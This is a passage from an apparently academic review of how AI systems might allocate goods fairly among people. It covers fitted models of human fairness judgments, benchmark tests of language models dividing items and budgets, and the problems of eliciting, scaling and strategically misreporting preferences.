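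Simplicity seems to be less of a problem for a pooled model, since a simple model can evidently fit the combined judgments of people who reason in different ways. Freedman and colleagues also fitted their kidney data with a model in which each attribute multiplies a patient's weight by a constant. This model keeps the profiles in the order shown above, provided that one column of the printed table is rearranged. As printed, the column suggests that several profiles change places, but its numbers are consistent with the model only if it lists the profiles in a different order from the rows. With the column rearranged, being 70 multiplies the weight by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.13 and the cancer by 0.29.

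For individual models, the builders suggest collecting more answers per person or using a hierarchical model like that of Kim and colleagues. Both should reduce random error, but a designer would still have to decide whether to trust someone's rule or their reactions to cases. Lee and colleagues left that decision to the participants. This seems the best available answer, though it took several hours of each person's time. Freedman and colleagues accept that their survey was too limited for real use, and say that patients, donors and medical staff would need to be involved.

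### Training a rule on votes

A designer can ask people to vote on whole rules instead of modelling their judgments of individual cases. Koster and colleagues (2022) did this with an investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Players start with different amounts of money and choose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back.

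The researchers began with three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, the libertarian rule pays people in proportion to what they put in, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their starting money that they put in. Suppose one player starts with 10 and three start with 4. Everybody contributes everything except one of the poorer players, who contributes nothing, and the fund grows by 60 per cent to 28.8. The players finish with these amounts:

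| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer contributor | Poorer non-contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 7.2 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 9.6 | 9.6 | 4 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the player who contributes nothing does best. In the experiment, contributions under this rule fell over time.

Koster and colleagues then trained simulated players on data from human players, and trained an AI system to find a redistribution rule that the simulated players would vote for. When real people played under this rule and the alternatives, a majority preferred the AI system's rule. It reduced the initial differences in wealth and gave little to players who contributed little.

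This method tests a rule by its consequences, including its effects on people's behaviour, which the kidney survey could not do. But the voters were also players, so they may have voted for whichever rule paid them most. In a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, a rule that took too much from the rich player could still win by three votes to one. Votes from people outside the game would be better evidence of what people with no stake in the outcome think should be done.

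### Letting participants set the objective

In most allocation systems, the designer decides what to maximise and participants report only how much they value each item. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study what happens if participants also report how much they dislike inequality. Their theoretical model uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula to adjust each participant's utility for this dislike, and the system then maximises the sum of the adjusted utilities.

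Although the paper is about dividing goods, its measures also work for the hotel drinks. Suppose both guests have a weight of 0.45 on being behind and 0.35 on being ahead. Each point of difference between them then takes 0.8 off the total:

| | Drink 2 (5, 8) | Drink 3 (4, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Total enjoyment | 13 | **15** |
| Total after the guests' dislike of inequality | **10.6** | 9.4 |

A manager who asks only about enjoyment serves drink 3, and one who also asks about inequality serves drink 2. Shirali and colleagues define the *loss* as the drop in total enjoyment, here 2 points, and the *gain* as the rise in the adjusted total, here 1.2. They also look at the person whose enjoyment falls most in relative terms, here guest B, whose enjoyment is 1.375 times as high under drink 3 as under drink 2.

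The loss, as a share of the total, provably grows at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, regardless of the number of people. The gain can be many times larger than the loss. But the worst-hit person's loss can grow in proportion to the number of participants, so someone may lose a lot even when the overall loss is small.

Shirali and colleagues conclude that their results can favour the participatory approach. Part of this follows from the definitions, because the system maximises the adjusted total and so the gain cannot be negative. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on whether people's feelings about inequality should count. Asking about these feelings separately does help a manager avoid the double counting described earlier.

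*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a practical version of this idea for groups that decide which projects to fund. It builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can jointly afford them. Before choosing among 30 proposals, participants vote on how much of the budget should follow individual votes and how much should follow "impact fields", which represent the group's shared values. They also vote on the weight of each field. Participants therefore set the trade-off directly instead of having it inferred from their choices. A percentage set by vote is easier to explain than a fitted parameter, but people may not know how it will affect the projects they care about.

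*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) studies AI systems assembled from models that different stakeholders contribute. It proposes that each model could rank the options in a decision, with a Borda count combining the rankings as in the food study. The researchers haven't built this part, and they themselves assembled and ran the systems they tested. They add that a system could weight decisions by how much each model contributes. That would give the most say to whoever supplies the most useful model, whereas the food charity's participants set each group's share of the votes according to its role.

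## Tests of language models as allocators

The food charity's voting system took a year of interviews to build. Describing each decision to a language model and using its answer would take much less work, but would be useful only if the model chose as people think it should. A model might predict people's judgments correctly and still choose differently when it makes the decision itself. It might also choose as people do under one wording of a question but not under another. The studies described here test what models choose and how stable those choices are, not how well models predict what people will say.

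The closest evidence on whether language models can predict people's judgments comes from rerunning human experiments with AI agents as participants. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, in which groups behind a veil of ignorance agree on a principle for distributing income. Like the human groups, the AI groups favoured the highest overall income with a guaranteed minimum, but they agreed on it far more uniformly. A system like this could predict the most popular answer and still badly underestimate how many people disagree with it. The results also depended on which language model the agents used and the language of their persona descriptions.

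### Dividing items as the Bonn students did

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared models directly with people. They gave Herreiner and Puppe's ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. Newer models have since replaced all four. The table shows the percentage of answers with each property, and one answer can have several.

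| | Students | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible gap | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Maximin | 34.4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Nobody envies anyone | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 38.6 |
| Largest total | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 36.2 | 16.8 |

GPT-4o was close to the students on maximin, but no model was close on equality. In problem 6, about a third of the students chose the division worth 45 to each person. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed (48, 60, 52), which gives everyone more than the equal division, while Llama usually proposed (48, 20, 97), which has the largest total.

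The models may have given these answers because they failed to find the equal division, not because they give equality less weight than people do. Their explanations often contained wrong comparisons and misused definitions. They also described handing out items one by one to whoever valued them highly. When the values a person places on items add up, giving each item to the person who values it most produces the largest total. A model that uses this shortcut to look for a fair division will therefore appear to favor maxsum.

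Hosseini and Khanna also told the models which goal to pursue, which helps to separate the two explanations. When told to make the outcome equal, GPT-4o found the perfectly equal division in 17 per cent of attempts across four problems, and Claude found it in 5 per cent. When told to maximise the total in a similar set of problems, Claude succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Since these models could seldom produce an equal division when asked for one, their failure to give one in other answers is weak evidence about their values.

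### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a short menu, in most cases the divisions that students had proposed most often, so the models no longer had to find a division themselves. GPT-4o now picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems. In problems 5 and 6, both GPT-4o and Claude picked it more than 80 per cent of the time. Llama and Gemini almost never did, although it was on the menu, so a failure to find it can't explain their choices.

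Hosseini and Khanna regard the answers that GPT-4o and Claude chose from a menu as closer to human values. Problem 5 is an exception, because the two models were far more egalitarian than the students, only 9 per cent of whom had proposed the equal division. But the students built their own divisions, so nobody knows how people would choose from the same menu. When the menu included the percentage of people who had proposed each option, GPT-4o picked the equal division in problem 5 significantly less often.

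Another menu contained only unequal divisions. GPT-4o chose (45, 45, 25) in 89 per cent of its answers and (48, 45, 25) in the other 11 per cent, although the only difference is that the first throws away an item worth 3 to one person. (The paper prints the first division as (45, 45, 45), but the items listed add up to (45, 45, 25).) Many of the Bonn students also threw items away, and GPT-4 may have favoured evenness in the same way on the health proposals. Gemini chose (92, 45, 20), the division with the largest total on the menu, in 93 per cent of its answers.

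### Rewording and reordering

The word "fairest" had a large effect. When Hosseini and Khanna asked instead for the "most desirable" allocation, or just for "an allocation", all four models most often chose the allocation with the largest total in three of the problems. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the Berkeley students in the salary experiment also gave different answers about which society was fairer and which they would prefer. To tell whether the models moved away from human judgments or followed them, we would need to ask people for the "most desirable" division of the same items.

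Changing the order of the items or the people, which should make no difference, changed the most common answer of every model except GPT-4o in at least one case. Asking for the answer in a fixed data format straight away, instead of letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer, changed the most common answer in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With the fixed format, Gemini gave the same division in problem 5 in 99 of 100 attempts, but in only 7 after the researchers shuffled the items, so its consistency in the first 100 attempts did not show a reliable preference.

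### A national budget in 72 lines

Dividing a public budget is a larger version of the same task. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 categories in 12 areas. Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were already available by then. Each model produced six budgets per country, 48 in total.

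The models gave pensions about a third of their actual share of spending and gave housing about four times its share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect what people talk about more than what governments spend. The layout of the question could explain some of the pattern too. Pensions had only 5 of the 72 lines, so a model that gave every line the same amount would give pensions 7 per cent:

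| Area | Lines | Share if all lines are equal | Models' average | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 7% | 15% | 40–45% |
| Health | 11 | 15% | 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 7 | 10% | 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 7 | 10% | 9% | 1–3% |
| Children and family | 6 | 8% | 6% | 8–10% |

In every area except children and family, the models' average is closer to an equal split than to actual spending. GPT-4o allocates 7.9 per cent to pensions in Spain, almost exactly an equal share. Repeating the test with all pensions on one line, or split across twenty, would show how much the result depends on how the list divides spending.

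Actual spending is also a poor measure of what people think should be done. Pension budgets reflect promises that governments made decades ago. The prompts described Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment as problems to solve, so a person who read them might well have moved money towards those problems.

The comparison between models doesn't depend on that yardstick. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent on average, more than three times GPT-4o's figure. Its six answers for Spain were nearly identical, but its answers for Germany ranged from 15 to 26 per cent. DeepSeek gave health in Spain anything from 7 to 24 per cent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for both countries, so consistent answers didn't necessarily reflect the facts. The paper's significance tests overstate the evidence for some of the smaller differences. One statistic is 49.5, but it can't exceed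 23 with 24 budgets per country, so the tests must have counted lines within an area as separate observations.

### A mayor and twelve workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models on long series of decisions in which, unlike in the tests above, each choice affects the next. They told each model that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to 12 workers, who were in fact smaller language models of varying ability. A worker earned a commission for every assignment, whether or not the answer was right. If a worker failed, the mayor could give the task to someone else. Each of the 63 series had 50 tasks and took about 100 decisions.

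After every decision, the mayor saw each worker's record and two overall measures. The return on investment was the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. The Gini coefficient measured how unequally the mayor had distributed the tasks:

$$G = \frac{\sum_j\sum_k \lvert x_j-x_k\rvert}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the number of tasks given to worker *j*, *n* is the number of workers and *x̄* is the average number of tasks per worker. If six of the twelve workers share all the tasks equally and the others get none, *G* is 0.5. If three share them, it is 0.75. The benchmark's score is (1 − *G*) times the return. The table shows a few of the 20 models and three simple rules.

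| Allocator | Equality (1 − *G*) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), ranked 1st | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, 4th | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4, 16th | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 (high), 20th | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random worker | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the workers with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

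Every model distributed tasks less equally than random choice would, and got a better return. GPT-5's distribution was about as unequal as if five of the twelve workers had shared all the tasks equally. Shi and colleagues call this lean towards efficiency utilitarian, but it isn't maxsum. An assignment earns the same commission whoever gets it, so the workers' total pay depends only on the number of assignments. The return measures what the town gets for its money. A mayor told to be both fair and efficient, as these models were, has reason to care about that, but the instructions didn't specify how to weigh fairness against efficiency.

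The scores are a poor guide to the models' values. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. The other two rules in the table beat all 20, even though one of them gave most of the work to a few people and Shi and colleagues designed the score to reward balance. GPT-5 did worse than Hunyuan-TurboS on both equality and return, so a preference for efficiency can't explain its result. Grok 4 did worse on both measures than the rule of choosing whoever had the fewest tasks.

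Poor use of evidence explains some of this. The mayor began with a table of each worker's results on standard tests. Grok 4's assignments correlated strongly with those results (0.88) but weakly with the returns workers actually achieved (0.26). For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Shi and colleagues didn't give the task to people, who might also have relied too much on the test results. Companies have since released successors to nearly all 20 models.

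Shi and colleagues also limited how much nine of the models could write before each decision, and concluded that models become more utilitarian when they think less. With the tightest limit, the Gini coefficient rose for eight of the nine, from 0.41 to 0.58 in the case of DeepSeek-V3. But the return fell for four of them. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while its return fell from 69 to 47, which looks more like worse decisions than a change of priorities. (The column headings in the paper's table of these results are wrong, but the values can be matched to other results.)

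Instructions that promised rewards for equal distributions, or threatened penalties for unequal ones, raised the equality score by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered the return by 6 or 7 points. Arguments for fairness had less effect. Under threat, Claude Sonnet 4's equality score rose from 0.48 to 0.70. This differs from Gemini's sensitivity to a shuffled list, because a mayor who learns of a penalty for inequality has a reason to change course. A model that ignored the penalty would also be harder to control.

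### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

A researcher who reads values directly from a model's choices will count its mistakes as values. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate the two together. Their score for an outcome is proportional to

$$S = \theta_m\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - \theta_{eq}\lvert X-Y\rvert + \theta_{env}E$$

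where *X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* its partner's and *E* an environmental outcome. The number *a* is the partner's share of the weight on money. With *a* = 1/2 and no weight on the environment, this is the total minus the gap, as in the rules for third-party deciders.

In the simplest version, the score enters a softmax choice rule with an added *lapse rate* ℓ, the probability that the chooser ignores the scores and picks at random among *K* options:

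$$P(j) = (1-\ell)\,\frac{e^{\beta S_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta S_k}} + \frac{\ell}{K}$$

On the hotel manager's table, a maximin chooser with precision 2 would serve drink 4 about once in 500 times. Adding a lapse rate of 0.1 raises this to about once in 37, so a single odd answer distorts the estimate of what the chooser values much less. Asking the same question several times helps to estimate the lapse rate, because random errors vary from one attempt to the next.

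For decisions made over several rounds, Abels and colleagues add parameters for looking only one step ahead, discounting the future and repeating the previous action. If their method assumed that everyone plans ahead, a hotel manager who served drink 2 twice would seem to care little about the worse-off guest, even though she may just have applied maximin one round at a time.

Abels and colleagues tested three recent but fairly small models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took 15 tests made up of one-off choices, such as dividing money between itself and someone else, and played three games lasting up to five rounds with a partner whose strategy it knew. All three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the one-off tests but almost none in the games, where they also gave less weight to the environment. Parameters fitted to the one-off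 tests underestimated how much money the models would take for themselves in the final round of every game, but parameters fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

These games show that a model's answers to short menus can be a poor guide to its behaviour over several rounds. Anyone planning to let a model hand out work for a year should therefore test it on a long series of assignments. The models had a stake in the games, so the results don't show that a third-party allocator would change in the same way.

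Joint estimation can't distinguish a consistent shortcut from a preference. Lapses are random by definition, but a shortcut such as giving each item to whoever values it most produces the same answer every time, so the estimate would show a strong preference for the total. The best check is to instruct the model to pursue the other goal and see whether it can. Abels and colleagues did this by giving the models personas with set priorities. When the persona cared only about equality, the estimated weight on equality in the games averaged 0.98 out of 1. When it cared only about the partner's share of the money, that share averaged 0.93. The models could therefore act on these goals, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their near-zero weights without a persona. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the same check on the Bonn problems.

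## What an AI decision-maker needs besides a fitted rule

An assistant that makes decisions for a household needs more than a rule fitted to people's choices. Gates and colleagues mention a robot that has to cook one meal for a vegan parent and a child who eats only orange food. Participants in their study saw each guest's utilities on a screen, already on a common scale, and did not have to consider whether the guests had told the truth or whether a drink would taste as expected. The robot would have to estimate the parent's and child's utilities, put them on a common scale, and allow for the chance that their reports or its predictions are wrong.

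### Asking people what they want

Language models often fail at the first step, finding out what everybody prefers. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on planning trips for simulated groups. Another model played the travellers, who mostly revealed their preferences only when asked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro collected 64 per cent of the preferences, and the others, including GPT-5.1, collected at most 31 per cent. Real families would probably volunteer more than these travellers.

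An assistant that applies maximin can protect the wrong person if it doesn't know everyone's preferences. For example, if it doesn't know that the child hates mushrooms, it may treat the parent as the worse-off of the two and serve mushroom risotto.

People may also withhold their preferences on purpose. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how much people reveal to an AI system that decides for their group, when revealing preferences is a burden. If two people have similar tastes, one can stay silent and rely on what the other reveals. Silence may therefore mean agreement, and an assistant that treats it as indifference will underestimate how much people want the shared favourite.

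Confidentiality matters too, because people who expect a leak have a reason to say less. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several users at once. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting restricted information fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of requests. The tests specified whose requests took priority, so they measured how well models follow a given policy, not how well models balance competing preferences.

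### Putting people on one scale

Once the assistant has everyone's ratings, it has to decide how to compare them. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, describe four established methods. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, use a fifth, in which everybody's utilities add up to the same total. Each method gives some people more influence over a maxsum choice:

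| Method | What it treats as equal for everybody | Who tends to gain influence |
|---|---|---|
| Just noticeable differences | The smallest improvement a person can detect | People who notice small differences |
| Satisfaction ratings | A point on the rating scale | People who use the whole scale |
| Comparison behind a veil of ignorance | Situations that an impartial person would find equally good | Depends on who makes the comparison |
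| 0–1 scaling | The distance from a person's worst option to their best | People with mild preferences |
| Equal totals | The sum of a person's utilities | People who like few of the options |

The first two methods assume that perceptions are comparable. But a wine expert who can tell twenty grades of Riesling apart doesn't necessarily enjoy the best one more than a guest who can tell only three apart. The veil method comes from Harsanyi, who assumed that everyone behind the veil would make the same comparisons, and many critics doubt that they would.

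Defenders of 0–1 scaling reply that it isn't meant to measure feelings. They think it fair to give everyone's best option the same weight, and likewise everyone's worst. But an option nobody would choose can change the result. In the hotel manager's table, 0–1 scaling gives drink 3 a total of 1.11 and drink 4 a total of 1.00. If there were a fifth drink that A rated at 3 and B at 0, B's rating of 2 for drink 4 would no longer be his lowest. Drink 4's total would then rise to 1.18, and it would beat drink 3.

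Equal totals favor the child who eats only orange food. Suppose there are four meals and the child likes only the carrot soup, while the parent dislikes the soup and likes the other three equally. Under 0–1 scaling, all four meals tie. Under equal totals, the soup scores 1 and each of the others scores 1/3, so the family eats soup.

Fleurbaey and Zuber have a different objection to 0–1 scaling when utilities are measured through gambles. If the scale runs from the worst outcome to the poverty line, a very cautious person just below the line can get lower priority than a less cautious person just above it. They propose giving everyone the same utility at the poverty line and making a small gain there worth the same to everyone. If people are risk averse, anyone below the line then has priority over anyone above it. This could work for an assistant that divides a household's money, but not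 for one choosing between soup and risotto, because it needs a quantity that everyone wants more of.

A designer can also impose a scale. Cheng and colleagues gave each traveller 2 points for every strong preference satisfied and 1 for every weak one, and subtracted the same points for violations. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest score by the highest. No model averaged above 55 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the models can't share benefits evenly. Part of the shortfall may come from the scale. A traveller with twelve wishes can score more than one with four, so even a plan that satisfied everybody completely could fall well short of 100 per cent.

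### Reasons to misreport

Once people know the rule, they may be able to profit from false ratings. Either guest can do this in the original table:

| Rule | False report | Drink served | Liar's true utility | Other guest's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | B rates drink 2 at 3 instead of 8 | 3 instead of 2 | 11 instead of 8 | 4 instead of 5 |
| Maxsum | A rates drink 4 at 14 instead of 12 | 4 instead of 3 | 12 instead of 4 | 2 instead of 11 |

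With 0–1 scaling, A's exaggeration no longer works, but she can still force a tie between drinks 3 and 4 by rating the other three drinks as equally worthless. She can also manipulate the product rule by claiming that drinks 2 and 3 are each worth only 2 to her, which gives drink 4 the largest product.

Researchers study this problem with *assistance games*, in which a machine helps people whose goals it has to learn. In the one-person version, which *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses, the person and the machine receive the same reward, so the person has no reason to mislead it. With several people, each wants the machine to favour them, which can give them a reason to mislead it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this case. The theorem covers procedures that always give everyone a best strategy,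 whatever the others do. It implies that if people's preferences can take any form, every such procedure leaves the choice to one person, limits the outcome to two options, or is a lottery between procedures of these kinds. Picking a person at random and choosing their favourite option would qualify, but most compromises would not.

They also show that the best lie is easy to calculate when a machine learns from demonstrations. Suppose an assistant copies the average spiciness of two people's cooking. If A cooks at 4 and B likes 6, B's best lie is to cook at 8, which brings the average to 6.

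But B then has to eat what he cooked, which can make honesty worthwhile. With whole-number utilities up to 12, B will always be honest if he cares more than 12 times as much about his own meal as about the assistant's, because any lie loses him at least one point on his own meal and gains him at most 12 on the assistant's. A smaller weight on one's own result also helps. In a vote between three options by three people, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when people care as much about the direct result of their own vote as about the group's decision. An assistant that watched a family cook for a month and then cooked for years would have little of this protection, since each person's own meals would soon matter much less than the assistant's.

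Fickinger and colleagues also mention payments as a remedy, with each person paying for the harm their report causes others. Under maxsum, B loses 9 points when A lies, so A would pay 9 to gain 8. But B would owe 8 even for an honest report, because without him A would have had drink 4. Few families would want to charge each other this way at dinner, and the scheme works only if everybody's points can be converted into money.

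The same problem affects the training of language models. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study systems that learn from several people's comparisons of possible outputs. They prove that people can gain by answering falsely under two existing methods, one that maximises average utility and one that maximises the utility of the worst-off person. Under the first method, a single strategic person can ruin the result in the worst case.

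With *k* people, any system that makes honesty always the best policy may also produce only 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit. A family of four could therefore lose three quarters of it. For example, the system may have to obey one person whose favourite option gives her 1 and the others nothing, when another option would have given everybody almost 1.

Exaggeration is easier to prevent when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose five people want the thermostat at 17, 19, 20, 21 and 24 degrees, and each is happier the closer it is to their ideal. If the assistant sets it to the median, 20, the person who wants 24 could ask for 40 without changing the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median in their method, which is approximately truthful under some restrictive assumptions.

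These results are mathematical and don't show how often relatives would lie to a kitchen robot. People who eat together every evening care about one another and know one another's tastes, so many lies would be pointless or obvious. Lying would be a bigger problem for a system that served thousands of strangers.

### Choosing before the outcome is known

The drink experiments gave exact utilities, but an assistant often has to guess them. Suppose a familiar curry is worth 4 to A and 4 to B. A new dish will be worth 10 to one of them and nothing to the other, and the assistant has no idea which.

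| | Familiar curry | New dish |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 8 | 10 |
| Expected utility of the person who expects least | 4 | 5 |
| Expected utility of whoever ends up worst off | 4 | 0 |

*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) notes that the expected total utility is the same whether the assistant adds up utilities before or after the uncertainty resolves, so maxsum favours the new dish either way. Maximin's choice depends on the order. If the assistant works out each person's expected utility and then takes the lowest, it serves the new dish. If it finds the lowest utility in each possible outcome and then averages, it serves the curry. Data on choices between outcomes that are certain can't show which version people would want.

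An argument in *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) supports choosing the curry. An adviser who followed maximin and knew who would like the new dish would recommend the curry whoever that person was, so the assistant should choose it without needing to ask. Fleurbaey's own example is a change in climate that will harm either the tropics or the high latitudes and leave the world much worse off in both cases. If everybody has a chance of gaining, nobody's expected utility may fall, and the change would then count as harmless under a rule based on expected utilities.

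The argument for the new dish is that A and B would both choose it for themselves. An assistant that serves curry overrules everyone it is supposed to help. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe this as a choice between irrationality and paternalism that faces anyone who wants to give the worst-off more priority than Harsanyi's theory allows.

Fleurbaey's compromise is to respect a unanimous preference for a risk when the risk can't create inequality. Suppose the new dish will be worth either 1 to both people or 9 to both, with equal chances. Each expects 5, so the assistant should serve it instead of the curry. Averaging the sum of logarithms, one way of writing the product rule, wrongly favors the curry (2.77 to 2.20). With the power mean, the assistant avoids this error by first converting each possible outcome into the utility that would be just as good if both people had it, then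 averaging. This gives 5 for the new dish, whatever the Atkinson parameter ε is. In the original problem, where one person gets 10 and the other nothing, the same method selects the curry if ε is above about 0.24.

This method still ignores whether people had a fair chance. If only one person can have a prize, tossing a coin for it scores no better than giving it to Ann. Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, the utilities should already include its value. The economic experiments suggest that it does matter to many people, so a designer would have to include that value in the utilities. The objection to gambling is weaker over a long series of dinners, because an assistant that keeps running totals can make up for a bad evening.

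Randomness can also encourage honesty. Suppose A wants the thermostat at 18 and B wants it at 22. If the assistant always picks the midpoint of their requests, B can ask for 26 and get 22 instead of 20. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, show that choosing the lowest or highest request at random removes this incentive. Each person still expects to be 2 degrees from their ideal, as at the midpoint, but one of them will always be 4 degrees away. If the assistant aims to minimize the distance for whoever ends up worst off, no truthful method can guarantee an expected distance below 1.5 times the midpoint's, which is 3 degrees in this case.

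### Should an assistant follow popular judgments?

Gates and colleagues call people's choices the "ground truth" for systems that help groups. One reason to agree is that somebody has to choose the rule, and an engineer's own taste would give that choice little legitimacy. Moore and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists often defend rules by citing their own intuitions about a few selected cases. A survey at least consults more people about more cases.

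Predictability is another reason. A family can plan around an assistant that chooses roughly as a sensible neighbour would, without needing to understand rules such as maximin. People may also accept an unwelcome dinner more readily if they recognise the reasoning behind it. The food charity's voting system offers some support for this, since most participants trusted the charity more after helping to build the system. But a family whose assistant follows a rule fitted to a survey of strangers would not have taken part in this way.

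A common judgment can be mistaken. In one of the Bonn problems, most deciders threw away an item that either person would have enjoyed. If the assistant copied them, it would throw away the last dessert because there was only one. Some people might endorse that choice after thinking about it, but the survey didn't ask them to reconsider.

Judgments also depend on how a question describes the case, and it can be hard to tell which differences in wording should matter. It seems reasonable that people followed maximin less when fruit was a matter of taste than when it supplied a needed vitamin. Changing "fairest" to "most desirable" might also change people's answers. A designer would then have to decide which question the assistant should answer, and more survey data wouldn't settle that.

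An AI decision-maker also needs to know whose judgments to use. A family in Nairobi has no obvious reason to let the views of 278 American internet users decide its meals. A representative sample would leave a similar problem, because everyone in a household might prefer maxsum for themselves even if most of the country prefers maximin. Popular judgment should therefore provide a default that the people affected can change.

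### Axioms, agreement and discussion

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that designers should use the theory of collective decisions to decide whose input to collect and how to combine it. Such work usually starts with requirements that any good rule should meet. One such requirement, the Pareto principle, would rule out throwing away the dessert, however many survey respondents wanted to. This approach makes a designer's commitments explicit and exposes conflicts between them, such as those shown by Gibbard's theorem and the two versions of maximin.

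When requirements conflict, someone still has to decide which to give up. Moore and colleagues observe that even the theorists who write the axioms rely on intuition to some degree. Formal social choice therefore needs human judgment, but it lets people apply that judgment to general principles, whose consequences are easier to check than those of a fitted weight.

A contractualist assistant would instead look for a choice that everyone affected could agree to. Following Levine and colleagues' theory, it might use a simple rule to choose an ordinary dinner but simulate a negotiation before booking the family holiday. It could use the product rule to estimate what people would agree to.

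But agreements reflect bargaining power. Suppose A has her own bottle in the fridge, worth 4 to her, while B has nothing to fall back on. The product rule should now count only A's gains above 4, so drink 3 gains her nothing and the rule switches to drink 4, her favourite. The four drinks are the same as before, but B's utility falls from 11 to 2 because A has a better alternative. A contractualist could reply that a fair agreement would ignore the bottle, but the assistant would then need a separate theory of which advantages count.

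The family could also talk it over. Discussion, unlike a table of ratings, lets people explain why they want something and change their minds. AI systems might help, though the evidence so far is limited. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups had to identify the best candidate from information spread among their members. A language model that facilitated at the group level was best at bringing out the relevant facts, while one that worked at the individual level was better at helping groups turn the facts they had into the right decision. That task had a correct answer, so the result doesn't show that a facilitator can help people whose wishes conflict.

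The family could compare a few sample weeks of dinners planned under different rules, choose a rule, and revise it when somebody objects. This is more practical than discussing every dinner, which would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Yang and colleagues say that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions, and they warn that ranking people by seniority can reinforce existing power. A family discussion can do the same, because a child may not want to contradict a parent. The assistant could ask each person privately first, but only if it can keep their answers confidential.
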